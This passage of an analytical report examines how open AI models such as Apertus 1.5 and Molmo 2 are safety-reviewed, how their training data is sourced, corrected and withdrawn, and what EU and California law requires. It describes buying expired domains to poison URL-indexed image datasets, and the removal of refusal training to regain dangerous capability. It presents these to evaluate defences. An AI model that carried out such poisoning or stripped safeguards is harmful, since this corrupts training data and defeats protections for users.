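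The head of safety and security recommends whether to release each candidate. The recommendation and the full test report inform the final decision, but the published description does not identify who makes it.

The team keeps its manual test criteria private because they could help people with malicious aims, and it shares the test report on request. Keeping the criteria private is sensible for questions about weapons, but it means outsiders cannot tell how bad a result would have to be to block a release.

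The team did not block the release over the failures in Serbian on health advice and false claims, because it judged the models an improvement on other common open-weight models. By this standard, a model could pass with known faults if its competitors had worse ones. Other languages may have similar problems. The first Apertus was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, and nobody has reported manual safety tests in most of them.

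A published checklist shows what the team did not test fully. The team did not finish preparing a benchmark for risks such as over-reliance on the model. It withheld the results of its manual tests on suicide and self-harm because it could not be sure the tests measured what they were supposed to. It did not test financial, legal or electoral advice.

For privacy, the checklist includes two safeguards, the removal of personal information and the Goldfish loss, but no tests. This leaves photographs poorly covered, because the team describes removing personal information only from text. Xu and colleagues also describe no attacks using spoken requests, although the models accept audio.

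Outsiders can find faults that a safety team misses. In a separate trial a month before release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations checked whether the models were ready for practical use. One company, OnPrem.ai, examined a fault in which the larger model requested information from an outside tool and then fabricated the tool's reply. A wrong setting caused the fault, and the team corrected it before release.

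### Why the case rests on limited ability

Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability, not its training to refuse. Since users can undo that training, the developers have to assess what the model could do for someone who has removed it. A release adds little risk if the model offers that person nothing beyond what the web and other free models already provide.

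The argument is convincing for these two models. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge, the larger Apertus model scored 43.8 per cent before it was trained as an assistant, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 78.0 per cent at the same stage. Both are free to download, so a person looking for dangerous help would have little reason to choose Apertus.

But the tests measured only the knowledge the models already had. Removing refusals does not show what a model could learn from further training on specialist documents, and Xu and colleagues do not describe testing this. Other researchers who had the data have restored missing biological knowledge to small models for less than $100 of computing time. A developer that relies on a model's limited ability for safety should therefore also test how cheaply an outsider could increase that ability.

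The argument also weakens as the models improve. The security company thought Apertus was of little use for automated attacks partly because the models could not reliably produce output in a fixed format. The team now wants the next generation to use outside tools while reasoning, which the current models can't do. That would make the models more useful for ordinary work but would probably remove part of the protection the company described.

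If a future Apertus model could give serious help with an attack, training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably would not make its weights safe to publish. The team could filter dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and check that further training did not restore the knowledge. If that failed, the team could withhold the weights and still publish the code and the harmless parts of the data, but this would be a difficult choice for a project whose purpose is to publish all three.

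### How Ai2 reviewed Molmo 2

Ai2 has published much more about Molmo 2's performance than about its safety. Its announcement of the model included tests of video understanding, counting and object tracking, as well as human ratings of the model's answers. Ai2 said the model was intended for research and education under its Responsible Use Guidelines. The announcement included no safety tests or information about who approved the release. Ai2 may have tested the model internally, so these omissions do not show that no review took place.

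Unlike the Apertus team, Ai2 trained Molmo 2 on some datasets limited to academic and non-commercial research. It released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence and asked users to review the sources before deciding whether the model suited their purpose. This gave Ai2 more training data but left users with a difficult legal question.

Clark and colleagues describe several filters for the video data. They started with more than 10 million clips, kept the informative ones and chose a varied sample. From one set of questions and answers, they removed non-English text, answers that did not match their questions, and questions about counting. These filters improve quality, but a harmful video could pass all of them.

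Ai2's method does have one advantage for safety, because human annotation can double as a content check on the videos that people annotate. People described the 104,000 videos in its main caption collection aloud, so somebody watched each one before Ai2 published its caption. A narrator would probably notice nudity or violence, though this helps only if narrators can report it and the project then acts. Software wrote a million questions from automatic captions for 200,000 videos, some of which came from keyword searches on YouTube, and nobody needed to watch those videos.

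Molmo2-8B resisted attacks that used pictures better than either Apertus model, although Apertus had the best-documented review. Some of Molmo2-8B's refusals may come from Qwen 3, the language model it is built on, or from the text conversations that Ai2 added to its training data. Running the same test on the variant built on Olmo would help to show which.

| | Apertus 1.5 | Molmo 2 |
|---|---|---|
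| Who decides | The head of safety recommends; the account of the tests does not name who decides | The announcement does not say |
| What the project publishes about safety | Benchmark scores, summaries of manual tests, a list of gaps | Guidelines for responsible use |
| What it withholds | Manual test criteria; the test report is available on request | The announcement mentions nothing withheld |
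| What is unchecked or undocumented | Most image and audio content, spoken attacks, manual tests in most languages | Safety tests of the model |

### Datasets that pass from project to project

Open projects reuse each other's data, so one project's review often depends on another's. Xu and colleagues list 20 image datasets used to train an auxiliary model, which helped them select text for their final models. They used 12 of the 20 as released, including six from Ai2, so any content check on those six was Ai2's.

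The same list includes two other open projects. One is LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a multimodal project that its developers also describe as fully open. It supplied the largest dataset, with about 10 million training sequences, but the Apertus team took only the part with permissive licences. The review therefore changed the training data, but for legal rather than safety reasons.

The two meme collections came through FineVision, a large compilation of image datasets from Hugging Face. Here the Apertus team did remove pictures that another model had flagged as unsafe. Anyone who downloads FineVision directly gets the data without that later check. These records show what the Apertus team changed, but not how the original publishers reviewed their data or who approved its release.

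EuroVLM had the highest attack success rate, 52.1 per cent, among the models that Xu and colleagues class as fully open. The results for Molmo 2 and EuroVLM came from a different project, which downloaded and tested the models. Publishing weights allows such outside tests even when the developer has documented none of its own, but these tests come too late to stop the release.

Projects could share checks on data in a similar way. The Apertus team could add a column to its licence spreadsheet to record who checked each dataset for sexual, violent or illegal content, when and how. The next project could then see from the empty entries which datasets it still needs to scan.

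## Controlling access, correcting errors and withdrawing data

Once a dataset is public, the publisher can still correct or delete its own copy and decide who may download that copy from then on, but it can't change the copies that other people hold. The publisher of a URL index also can't control what new users receive, because the pictures are on other people's websites.

### Links that change owner

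Website owners rent their domain names. If an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide which picture appears at the old address. The index still lists that address with its original caption, so the new owner can change what later users download. Deliberately planting misleading training examples this way is a form of data poisoning.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten public datasets someone could control by buying expired domains that host their images. For $60 a year, they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in either LAION-400M (about 40,000 pictures) or COYO-700M, a similar index. Older datasets are generally more exposed. Expired domains hosted 0.29 per cent of the images in the English part of LAION-5B, from 2022, but 6.48 per cent of those in PubFig, a set of face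 photographs from 2010. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and even on the day of its release, domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 hosted 0.1 per cent of its images.

Such small shares can do damage. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025 per cent) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-style model on the result. The model mislabelled a chosen picture in 60 per cent of attempts. In a second test, replacing the same number of pictures made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time.

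The attack works only on people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To count these downloads, the team bought several expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests without serving any pictures. It could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but it found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. The one suspicious domain in CC3M, an older Google index, belonged to a reseller that answered every image request with an advertisement.

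Pictures often change, though most changes are harmless. Carlini and colleagues compared later downloads of LAION-400M with the original CLIP lists and counted 175 million changed pictures by April 2022, over 40 per cent of the dataset, and 183 million by August. The web probably changes more slowly than the April figure suggests, since only 8 million more pictures changed over the next four months. Some of the initial difference may come from how the two groups downloaded and resized the files.

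### Checking pictures against published hashes

A publisher can protect users by listing an exact hash of each picture. The download program computes the hash of what it receives and discards the picture if the hashes differ. Six of the indexes, including LAION's, added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. Carlini's team also added the check to img2dataset, the program most people use to download such datasets. LAION later used its hashes to find links to known abuse images.

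Exact hashes also reject a picture that a website has merely resized or saved again. The team still had the original files of CC3M from 2018, so it could measure the loss after five years:

| CC3M images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |

A user who enforced the check would keep only a third of the dataset and lose 1.8 million pictures still online. A perceptual hash would accept most harmless changes, but an attacker can design a picture to match one. The hashes also can't reveal changes made before the publisher computed them. LAION computed its hashes in early 2023, months after it released LAION-5B, so a picture replaced in between would pass the check.

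A hosted corpus avoids the problem because every user receives the same files. It can still preserve an error that the original website has since corrected. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone who timed their edits well could get false text into 6.5 per cent of the English articles in a snapshot, though they expected bans and limits on editing to prevent this in practice. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied its editors' corrections before publishing it, it would catch about 90 per cent of the vandalism that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50 per cent if it waited five minutes.

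### What happened when Apertus downloaded from URL lists

Downloading from an index also means connecting to a huge number of unfamiliar websites. In the Apertus team's first attempts, requests to sites on security blocklists repeatedly set off alarms at the supercomputing centre. The download program kept retrying, and internet providers eventually blocked an address that the whole centre shared. Filtering with one widely used blocklist was not enough. Xu and colleagues report that they paused the downloads while they built their filtering proxy, which uses several lists.

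The proxy rejected under 0.01 per cent of downloads, but it can block only sites that somebody has already reported. If someone bought an expired domain and replaced a few photographs, the site might not appear on any blocklist. A hash check would detect the replaced photographs but would not stop the program from contacting a dangerous site, so a careful user needs both the proxy and the hash check.

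### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

In April 2019 the publishers of two datasets of people took them offline after an investigation criticised how they had collected the images. Microsoft had taken the face photographs in MS-Celeb-1M from the web without consent. The dataset was supposed to show celebrities but included private individuals. DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus, and its creators had broken the rules of the university's ethics board.

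Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, looked for what remained:

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original | On Academic Torrents and Archive.org | None found |
| Derived datasets still available with the original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in 2020, in a 20 per cent sample of papers citing the data | 54 | 73 |

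If the sample is representative, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M about 270 times in 2020 and DukeMTMC about 365 times. DukeMTMC remained in use even though its original files seemed to have disappeared, because researchers mostly used a derived version made for recognising the same person in different cameras. Removing every copy of an original dataset may therefore do little if people prefer a derived one. In a blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the researchers who made these estimates counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and were published after its withdrawal.

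Some of this use was by researchers with good intentions. Imperial College London offered a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M for a face recognition competition in 2019. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) used that version to study how being in such a dataset affects a person, because a realistic experiment needed a large dataset of faces.

Many researchers may not have known that they should stop using withdrawn datasets. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) reviewed six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or partly removed. Only the creators of Tiny Images, a collection with offensive labels, publicly asked people to delete their copies. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", but gave no reason on the dataset's own page. Somebody uploaded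 the dataset to Academic Torrents less than two months later.

Even the clear request about Tiny Images did not affect every dataset made from it. CIFAR-10, which contains some of the same pictures, is still a standard test set, and researchers used it in the 2023 experiments on memorised images.

Licences did not stop the spread either. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited users from sharing the data or anything derived from it. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories with models trained on the dataset, and 18 of them released the models under licences that permit commercial use. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) observes that many publishers ask for research use only but can't enforce this once others have the files.

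There is some evidence that use eventually declines after a dataset is withdrawn. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. The researchers found these projects through Google, after searching GitHub for the dataset's name turned up no machine learning systems. But their search would have missed companies' private code and projects that use the data without naming it.

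A clearer withdrawal notice would at least help people who want to comply. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that a repository keep a permanent page at the dataset's old address explaining why its creators withdrew it. Peer reviewers could then check whether a dataset is still acceptable. Luccioni and colleagues also want a central directory, since researchers currently have to search several sites to check a dataset's status.

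### Following one deletion request

The 399 links to photographs of children that Human Rights Watch reported to LAION show how far a deletion request can reach.

LAION deleted the link to the photograph, so people who download the cleaned index, Re-LAION-5B, do not receive the link. The photograph stays online until the website's owner removes it.

LAION took down every copy of the LAION-5B index that it knew of and could reach. It urged other holders to switch to the new version or use it to clean their existing copies, but this is voluntary, and LAION cannot check who has done it.

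Carlini and colleagues noticed that people rarely download the billion-image datasets whole and more often use smaller datasets derived from them, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which draws almost all its images from LAION-5B. LAION applies its stricter filter to the derived datasets it releases, but other publishers have to clean their own. This is easy if they kept the web addresses. If they kept only resized pictures, they can't identify a photograph by its address or an exact hash, and would need a perceptual hash or a visual search.

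A request to remove a photograph does not change models that have already been trained. Developers can only leave the photograph out of the training data for their next model.

Apertus has an unusual partial remedy for this last step. According to a use policy quoted in *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the developers will regularly publish a file of hashes based on the deletion requests they receive. Anyone who runs the model can use the file to remove the personal data from its answers, and the policy strongly advises downloading a new one every six months. However, the information stays in the weights, and anyone running the model privately can ignore the file. If the hashes match only exact spellings, a name spelled differently could also get past the filter.

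A publisher that knows who has its data can do more to withdraw it. *BabelFake* (2026) describes a collection of real and faked recordings of volunteers, which its creators plan to share only with verified academic researchers. If a volunteer withdraws, the creators will delete the original recordings and every fake that uses the person's face or voice. They will also notify every recipient, whose signed agreement requires them to delete their copies. The creators accept that they can't recall those copies, so deletion depends on the recipients' honesty. The procedure does not mention models that recipients have already trained on the data.

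### Corrections that never reach the corpus

Errors can persist even when nobody objects to correcting them. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) checked whether public text datasets include corrections to EU laws and retractions of scientific papers. One legal dataset still contained 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors (95.5 per cent), although the EU had published the corrections. A corpus of scientific papers included about 12,200 retracted papers and contained no mention of the retraction for 79 per cent of them.

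An AI model did nearly all the reading and classification for this study, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops related tools, so an independent check would be useful. The study did not show that the errors in these datasets caused errors in models' answers. The basic cause of the dataset errors is that the datasets contain the text as first published, and nobody added the corrections, which are separate documents.

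Labelling corrections could solve part of the problem. When Gracia showed five language models the original and corrected passages without labels, they chose the corrected one 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When each passage had a date and a label that identified the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. Those labels were in the prompt, so the test does not show whether labels in training data would work as well.

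Image datasets could use a similar field to record a corrected caption or a changed licence. Publishers should delete illegal or private pictures rather than label them, since a label would help people find them.

Corrections also make experiments harder to repeat. If a publisher silently replaces a file, two teams may use different data under the same name. For example, several versions of Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements that students have used for decades, circulated with different values. Version numbers solve this problem for ordinary corrections. Withdrawing data creates a conflict because researchers may need the old version to find out why a model trained on it behaves as it does. An archive with restricted access could keep that version.

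### Five ways to give access

A publisher does not have to choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing. These are the main options:

| Form of access | Who can audit the data | Who can misuse it | Can the publisher correct errors? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | Anyone | Only in its own copy and new versions | Hosting, handling complaints |
| Gated download | Approved applicants | Approved applicants and anyone they pass it to | As above, but it can notify recipients | Checking applicants, keeping records |
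| Search tool without bulk download | Anyone, one query at a time | People looking for a particular person or picture | Yes, for all users at once | Building and running the search index |
| Supervised access in a secure facility | A few vetted visitors | Very few people | Yes, because there is only one copy | Premises, staff, vetting |
| Written summary | Nobody, beyond checking the description | Almost nobody | Yes, but readers can't verify it | Writing and updating |

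Full publication allows the widest range of checks, including retraining a model without part of the data. It works best when people have a quick way to complain. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a collection of posts by AI agents, promises to acknowledge a takedown request within 24 hours and act on it within 30 days. Deleting material from the published copy does not delete it from copies that others downloaded during those 30 days.

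Some publishers restrict access to their data or weights more strictly than others. To download Re-LAION-5B, applicants must state their affiliation and consent to using possibly explicit material for research. BabelFake's creators intend to verify that applicants belong to an academic institution. Apertus's weights have the lightest restrictions of the three, but the developers can send updates to everyone who accepted the use policy. Such light restrictions stop few people, but they give the publisher a list of users to contact if it later finds a fault.

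A search tool without downloads would suit someone who wants to know whether a particular photograph is in the corpus. Ai2's OLMoTrace shows that fast public search of a huge text corpus is affordable, although Ai2 also publishes the corpus. With search alone, outsiders would depend on the publisher's index and ranking, and could not count faces across the whole corpus or test a new filter on it. A tool that accepted lists of hashes would let a child-protection organisation check for known abuse images without receiving the data. A publisher might want to block searches by name or face to protect people from stalkers.

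Secure facilities are slow and expensive, but they can hold material that nobody may lawfully distribute. Researchers at Purdue University, for example, study abuse images in a police facility. With an ordinary web corpus, however, the owner decides who gets in, and a company may not want to admit its critics. An independent body could decide instead.

A written summary of the training data reveals the least data but also allows the least scrutiny. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) publishes one for Apertus 1.5, along with the full list of datasets. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* graded the summary C and C+ and gave its section on scraped data very low marks on most measures.

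### The case against gates

Critics of gated access argue that it keeps out honest outsiders, while people determined to misuse the material find a copy elsewhere. The history of LAION's data supports the first claim. Human Rights Watch found the children's photographs and Robert Kneschke found his own pictures, and neither would have qualified as an academic researcher. Birhane and colleagues, who audited LAION-400M, oppose withdrawing datasets in response to audits like theirs. They call it a step backwards because it makes the data harder for researchers to study and leaves the underlying problems unaddressed.

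Mirrors are a problem even for a gate that works well, since one leak is enough. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of passing on the data, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking a dataset, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 20 recipients, it is about 2 per cent. A gate is therefore much more useful for a small, sensitive collection such as BabelFake than for a general corpus with thousands of users. It also has to be in place from the first release. MS-Celeb-1M spread from copies that people had made while it was freely available, and the gate on Re-LAION-5B does not restrict existing copies of LAION-5B.

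The exclusion of independent researchers is easier to fix. A publisher could let anyone search the corpus and restrict only bulk downloads. An independent panel could consider download requests from applicants without a university affiliation. With such a search tool, Human Rights Watch could have looked for children's photographs without downloading the whole index, and photographers could have checked for their own work.

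## What the law requires of open releases

The EU and California both require AI developers to describe their training data, but neither requires them to publish it. A project that has released its whole corpus still has to write a summary of it. EU law exempts open models from some other duties, on the theory that outsiders can inspect them.

### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which people can adapt to many tasks. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into pictures or video. Large vision-language models and image generators can qualify, but an image encoder such as CLIP would not by itself, because it generates neither language nor pictures.

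A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Xu and colleagues started from Apertus 1.0, which had learned from 15 trillion tokens, and added 4 trillion for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger:

smaller model = 6 × 8 billion × 19 trillion ≈ 9.1 × 10²³

larger model = 6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴

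Both are well above 10²³ operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and imposes more duties. Training the larger Apertus model took about 70 per cent of that amount, so a successor trained with one and a half times as much computation would exceed the threshold.

The duties fall on the model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a developer that uploads a model to a public repository is its provider, and the website that hosts the files is not. If a consortium builds the model, the coordinator is usually the provider. Developers outside the EU, such as the Apertus team in Switzerland and Ai2 in Seattle, have the same duties if they offer a general-purpose model in the EU.

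### What the open-source exemption lifts

| Duty | Open model that qualifies for the exemption | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
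| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from cyberattacks | Does not apply | Required |

Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and a summary of their training data because, as the Commission points out in its guidelines, an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. The policy must cover how the developer finds and obeys machine-readable opt-outs.

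To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone use, modify and pass on the model for free. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it bars commercial use, forbids redistribution or requires a separate agreement from companies with many users. The developer may sell optional support, but it loses the exemption if it offers the model only through its own website and shows advertisements there.

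The exemption does not require developers to publish their training data, so an open-weight model with a secret training set can qualify just as a fully open one can.

Apertus may not qualify for the exemption, because users must accept a use policy before they download it. The guidelines allow proportionate safety terms and identity checks, so the policy does not necessarily disqualify it. But they also treat collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the data serves only the model's security. Xu and colleagues use the acceptance step to record each user's agreement and to send updates, and it is unclear whether that counts as security. Losing the exemption would probably create little extra work for the team, since it has already published much of the documentation. As a Swiss project, it would also need a representative in the EU.

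### Publishing a dataset without a model

These duties apply to providers of models, so an organisation that publishes only a dataset does not have to write a summary or a copyright policy. Copyright, privacy and criminal law still apply to the copies LAION makes for its URL index and the captions it publishes.

The developers who train on a dataset therefore have to describe it, though they may know less about its origins than its publisher does. Their summaries must explain how they respected opt-outs, including any steps the dataset's publisher took. A developer that trained on LAION-5B could describe LAION's filters but could not check opt-outs from the index, which lacks the page addresses.

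### What a training summary reveals

Developers must write the summary on a form that the Commission issued in July 2025, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training and has three parts: general information, data sources, and the handling of opt-outs and illegal content. This is how a summary that meets only the minimum compares with the corpus itself:

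| Question | Minimum summary | Published corpus or index |
|---|---|---|
| How many pictures are there? | One of three ranges, the middle one from 1 million to 1 billion | An exact count |
| Which public datasets did the developer use? | The names of the large ones and a general description of the rest | All of them, if the publisher recorded the sources |
| Which websites did the developer scrape? | The top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content | Every address, if the publisher kept it |
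| Which works did it license? | Whether there are any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video | Any works that the licence allows it to publish |
| Is a particular photograph included? | No answer | A search can find it |
| How did the developer remove illegal content? | A general description | Outsiders can test the filters |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type, such as images, that the developer used. No more than 33 datasets of each type can pass that test. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model learned from 821.6 million image samples, all from openly available datasets, so the cut-off would be:

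821.6 million × 0.03 ≈ 24.6 million samples

The Apertus team names every dataset, though the law doesn't require it to. A developer that disclosed only the legal minimum could leave out the name of a collection with 24 million pictures. It could also leave out NudeNet, a dataset of only about 700,000 pictures in which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found abuse images.

The list of scraped websites is also shorter for small and medium-sized companies, which need to name only the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If one scraped a million domains, it could leave out 999,000 of them. A photographer's small website would probably not be on the list. A photographer who sells through a large stock agency might find the agency's domain, but could not tell whether the developer had used any particular picture. The Commission recommends that developers answer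 questions about domains they have not listed, but this is voluntary.

Developers must name the commercially available AI models whose output they trained on, but not those they used only to clean or enrich data. These rules matter especially for multimodal models because the template lists written descriptions of images as an example of enrichment. A developer could therefore have another company's model caption millions of pictures without reporting it.

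The template also doesn't explain how to report a URL index. It has one section for public datasets compiled by others and another for material the developer scraped. With an index, another organisation compiles the list, but the developer downloads the pictures. A developer that reports only the index can give the dataset's name and a link without listing any domains. That may be enough if the index is still online, since readers can look up the addresses there.

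The European Commission accepts that the summary of training data is much less detailed than the data itself. It wanted to protect trade secrets, including how developers choose and mix their sources. It therefore requires little information about licensed data, reasoning that rights holders already know about their own agreements. This does not help people who appear in licensed photographs, because they may not own the copyright.

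The developer must publish the summary by the time it releases the model, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

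### How well the first summaries did

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found only four (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They also assessed a file Microsoft published with its Phi-4 model. It resembled the template, but Microsoft had never labelled it as the summary the Act requires.

The template was split into 242 small checks, such as whether the developer had given contact details. Each check was scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and the important ones counted for more. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find and understand it.

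| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Only Microsoft's file failed. In response to the template's question about scraped data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information. It omitted the section on user data.

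A developer can get a good grade by completing the form well without revealing much about its data. Bria AI reported that it had trained only on licensed data. The template requires almost no information about such data, so the company could earn an A for usefulness without identifying a single picture. The grades also lack the safeguard of two independent assessments, because one researcher did the scoring and another checked it.

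Blankvoort and colleagues found no training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), the same researchers argue that well-funded companies can certainly write a summary if small open projects have managed to. They suspect the companies were taking advantage of the year between August 2025, when the duty began, and August 2026, when the Commission could first enforce it.

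The comparison is fair in terms of the work involved. But open projects that have already published their data reveal nothing new by summarising it, while a company may fear that a summary would help competitors and prompt lawsuits.

The good grades for Apertus were for the text-only version. The researchers' laboratory, AIAL, graded the summary for the multimodal Apertus 1.5 much lower, perhaps partly because the template is poorly suited to pictures downloaded from lists of URLs. Readers can still check the team's full list of datasets, so the weaker summary matters less than it would for a closed model.

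### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for every provider with turnover of €500 million or less, including small non-profits.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, and about 20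 about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the questions about training data went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of it nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. So a year after the duty to publish a summary began, about 20 companies still had not published one, and others may have been discussing theirs with the office. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among those contacted, but the Commission has not published which companies received which questions.

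In October the Commission was still reviewing the answers, and according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the requests do not establish any violation. Even a strict review would not show whether a company had trained on Robert Kneschke's photographs, because the AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template properly but not whether particular works were in the training data.

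In its reply to a resolution on copyright and generative AI, the European Commission (2026) notes that the European Parliament considers the existing copyright directive insufficient and wants more transparency, voluntary licensing and fair pay for rights holders.

### California and the federal government

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to the public since January 2022, and requires their developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists 12 kinds of information, including:

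- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data and first used it

California requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes personal information, a more direct requirement than any in the EU template. A developer that had used CommonPool, which contains résumés and passports, would have to answer yes. But the law does not require a list of scraped domains or define how detailed the required high-level summary must be. Developers complain that too much detail would help competitors copy their methods. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

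California's law exempts only systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government. Non-profits and developers of open models have to comply. The law also covers anyone who substantially changes a system by further training it, if the result is for the public. A small company that adapts Apertus might therefore have to provide a summary in California but not in the EU, where the threshold for modified models is much higher.

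State laws on the most advanced models, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not cover most open projects. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about fourteen times as many as the larger Apertus model used. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These laws concern the risks of very capable models and do not require developers to publish their training data.

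The debate in Washington has mostly been about weights. Even the House committee chairs' plan for American open-weight models could fully succeed without any developer publishing its training data. The Open Source Initiative has urged policymakers to distinguish open-weight models from those that meet its definition of open-source AI.

PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* observes that the Californian and EU rules are both based on the assumption that transparency about training data will make developers accountable for their models' outputs. This is plausible for copyright, since an owner who finds a source in a training-data summary can ask about it. The assumption is weaker for safety. Friedrich and colleagues' image generator still produced many unsafe pictures after they removed every known unsafe image from its training data, so even an accurate summary would have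 given a misleading impression of the model.

### Whether the exemption rewards useful openness

Supporters of the EU exemption argue that open models help research and innovation, and that the public can already see what a closed developer would have to document. This is a good argument for a project like Apertus, because its technical report, code and dataset list give the AI Office more information than a standard file would. Writing the same information twice would take university staff away from more useful work.

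The exemption saves more work for a developer that has documented little than for one that has documented everything. A company that releases weights with a short description of the model avoids substantial documentation work, whereas the Apertus team had already done most of this work for its own model. The exemption therefore rewards developers for releasing weights but gives them almost no reason to publish data.

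When developers calculate whether a model has passed 10²⁵ operations, the guidelines require them to include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is public. A developer close to the threshold could therefore stay below it by publishing its synthetic data. The exception exists because synthetic data on the web is hard to tell apart from other public data, so this incentive seems accidental.

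Lawmakers could fix the mismatch by exempting only developers that publish a full list of their datasets. Developers that keep their sources secret would have to write the documentation, while fully open projects would have nothing more to do. The list would not need to include the files themselves, so it would not spread private or illegal images, although it could point people to datasets that contain them.

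### Whether it removes scrutiny from irreversible releases

Critics can object that the exemption treats open-weight models as less risky, when they arguably need more checking before release because nobody can recall their weights. The AI Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its recall, but for an open-weight model this would mainly affect the official download page.

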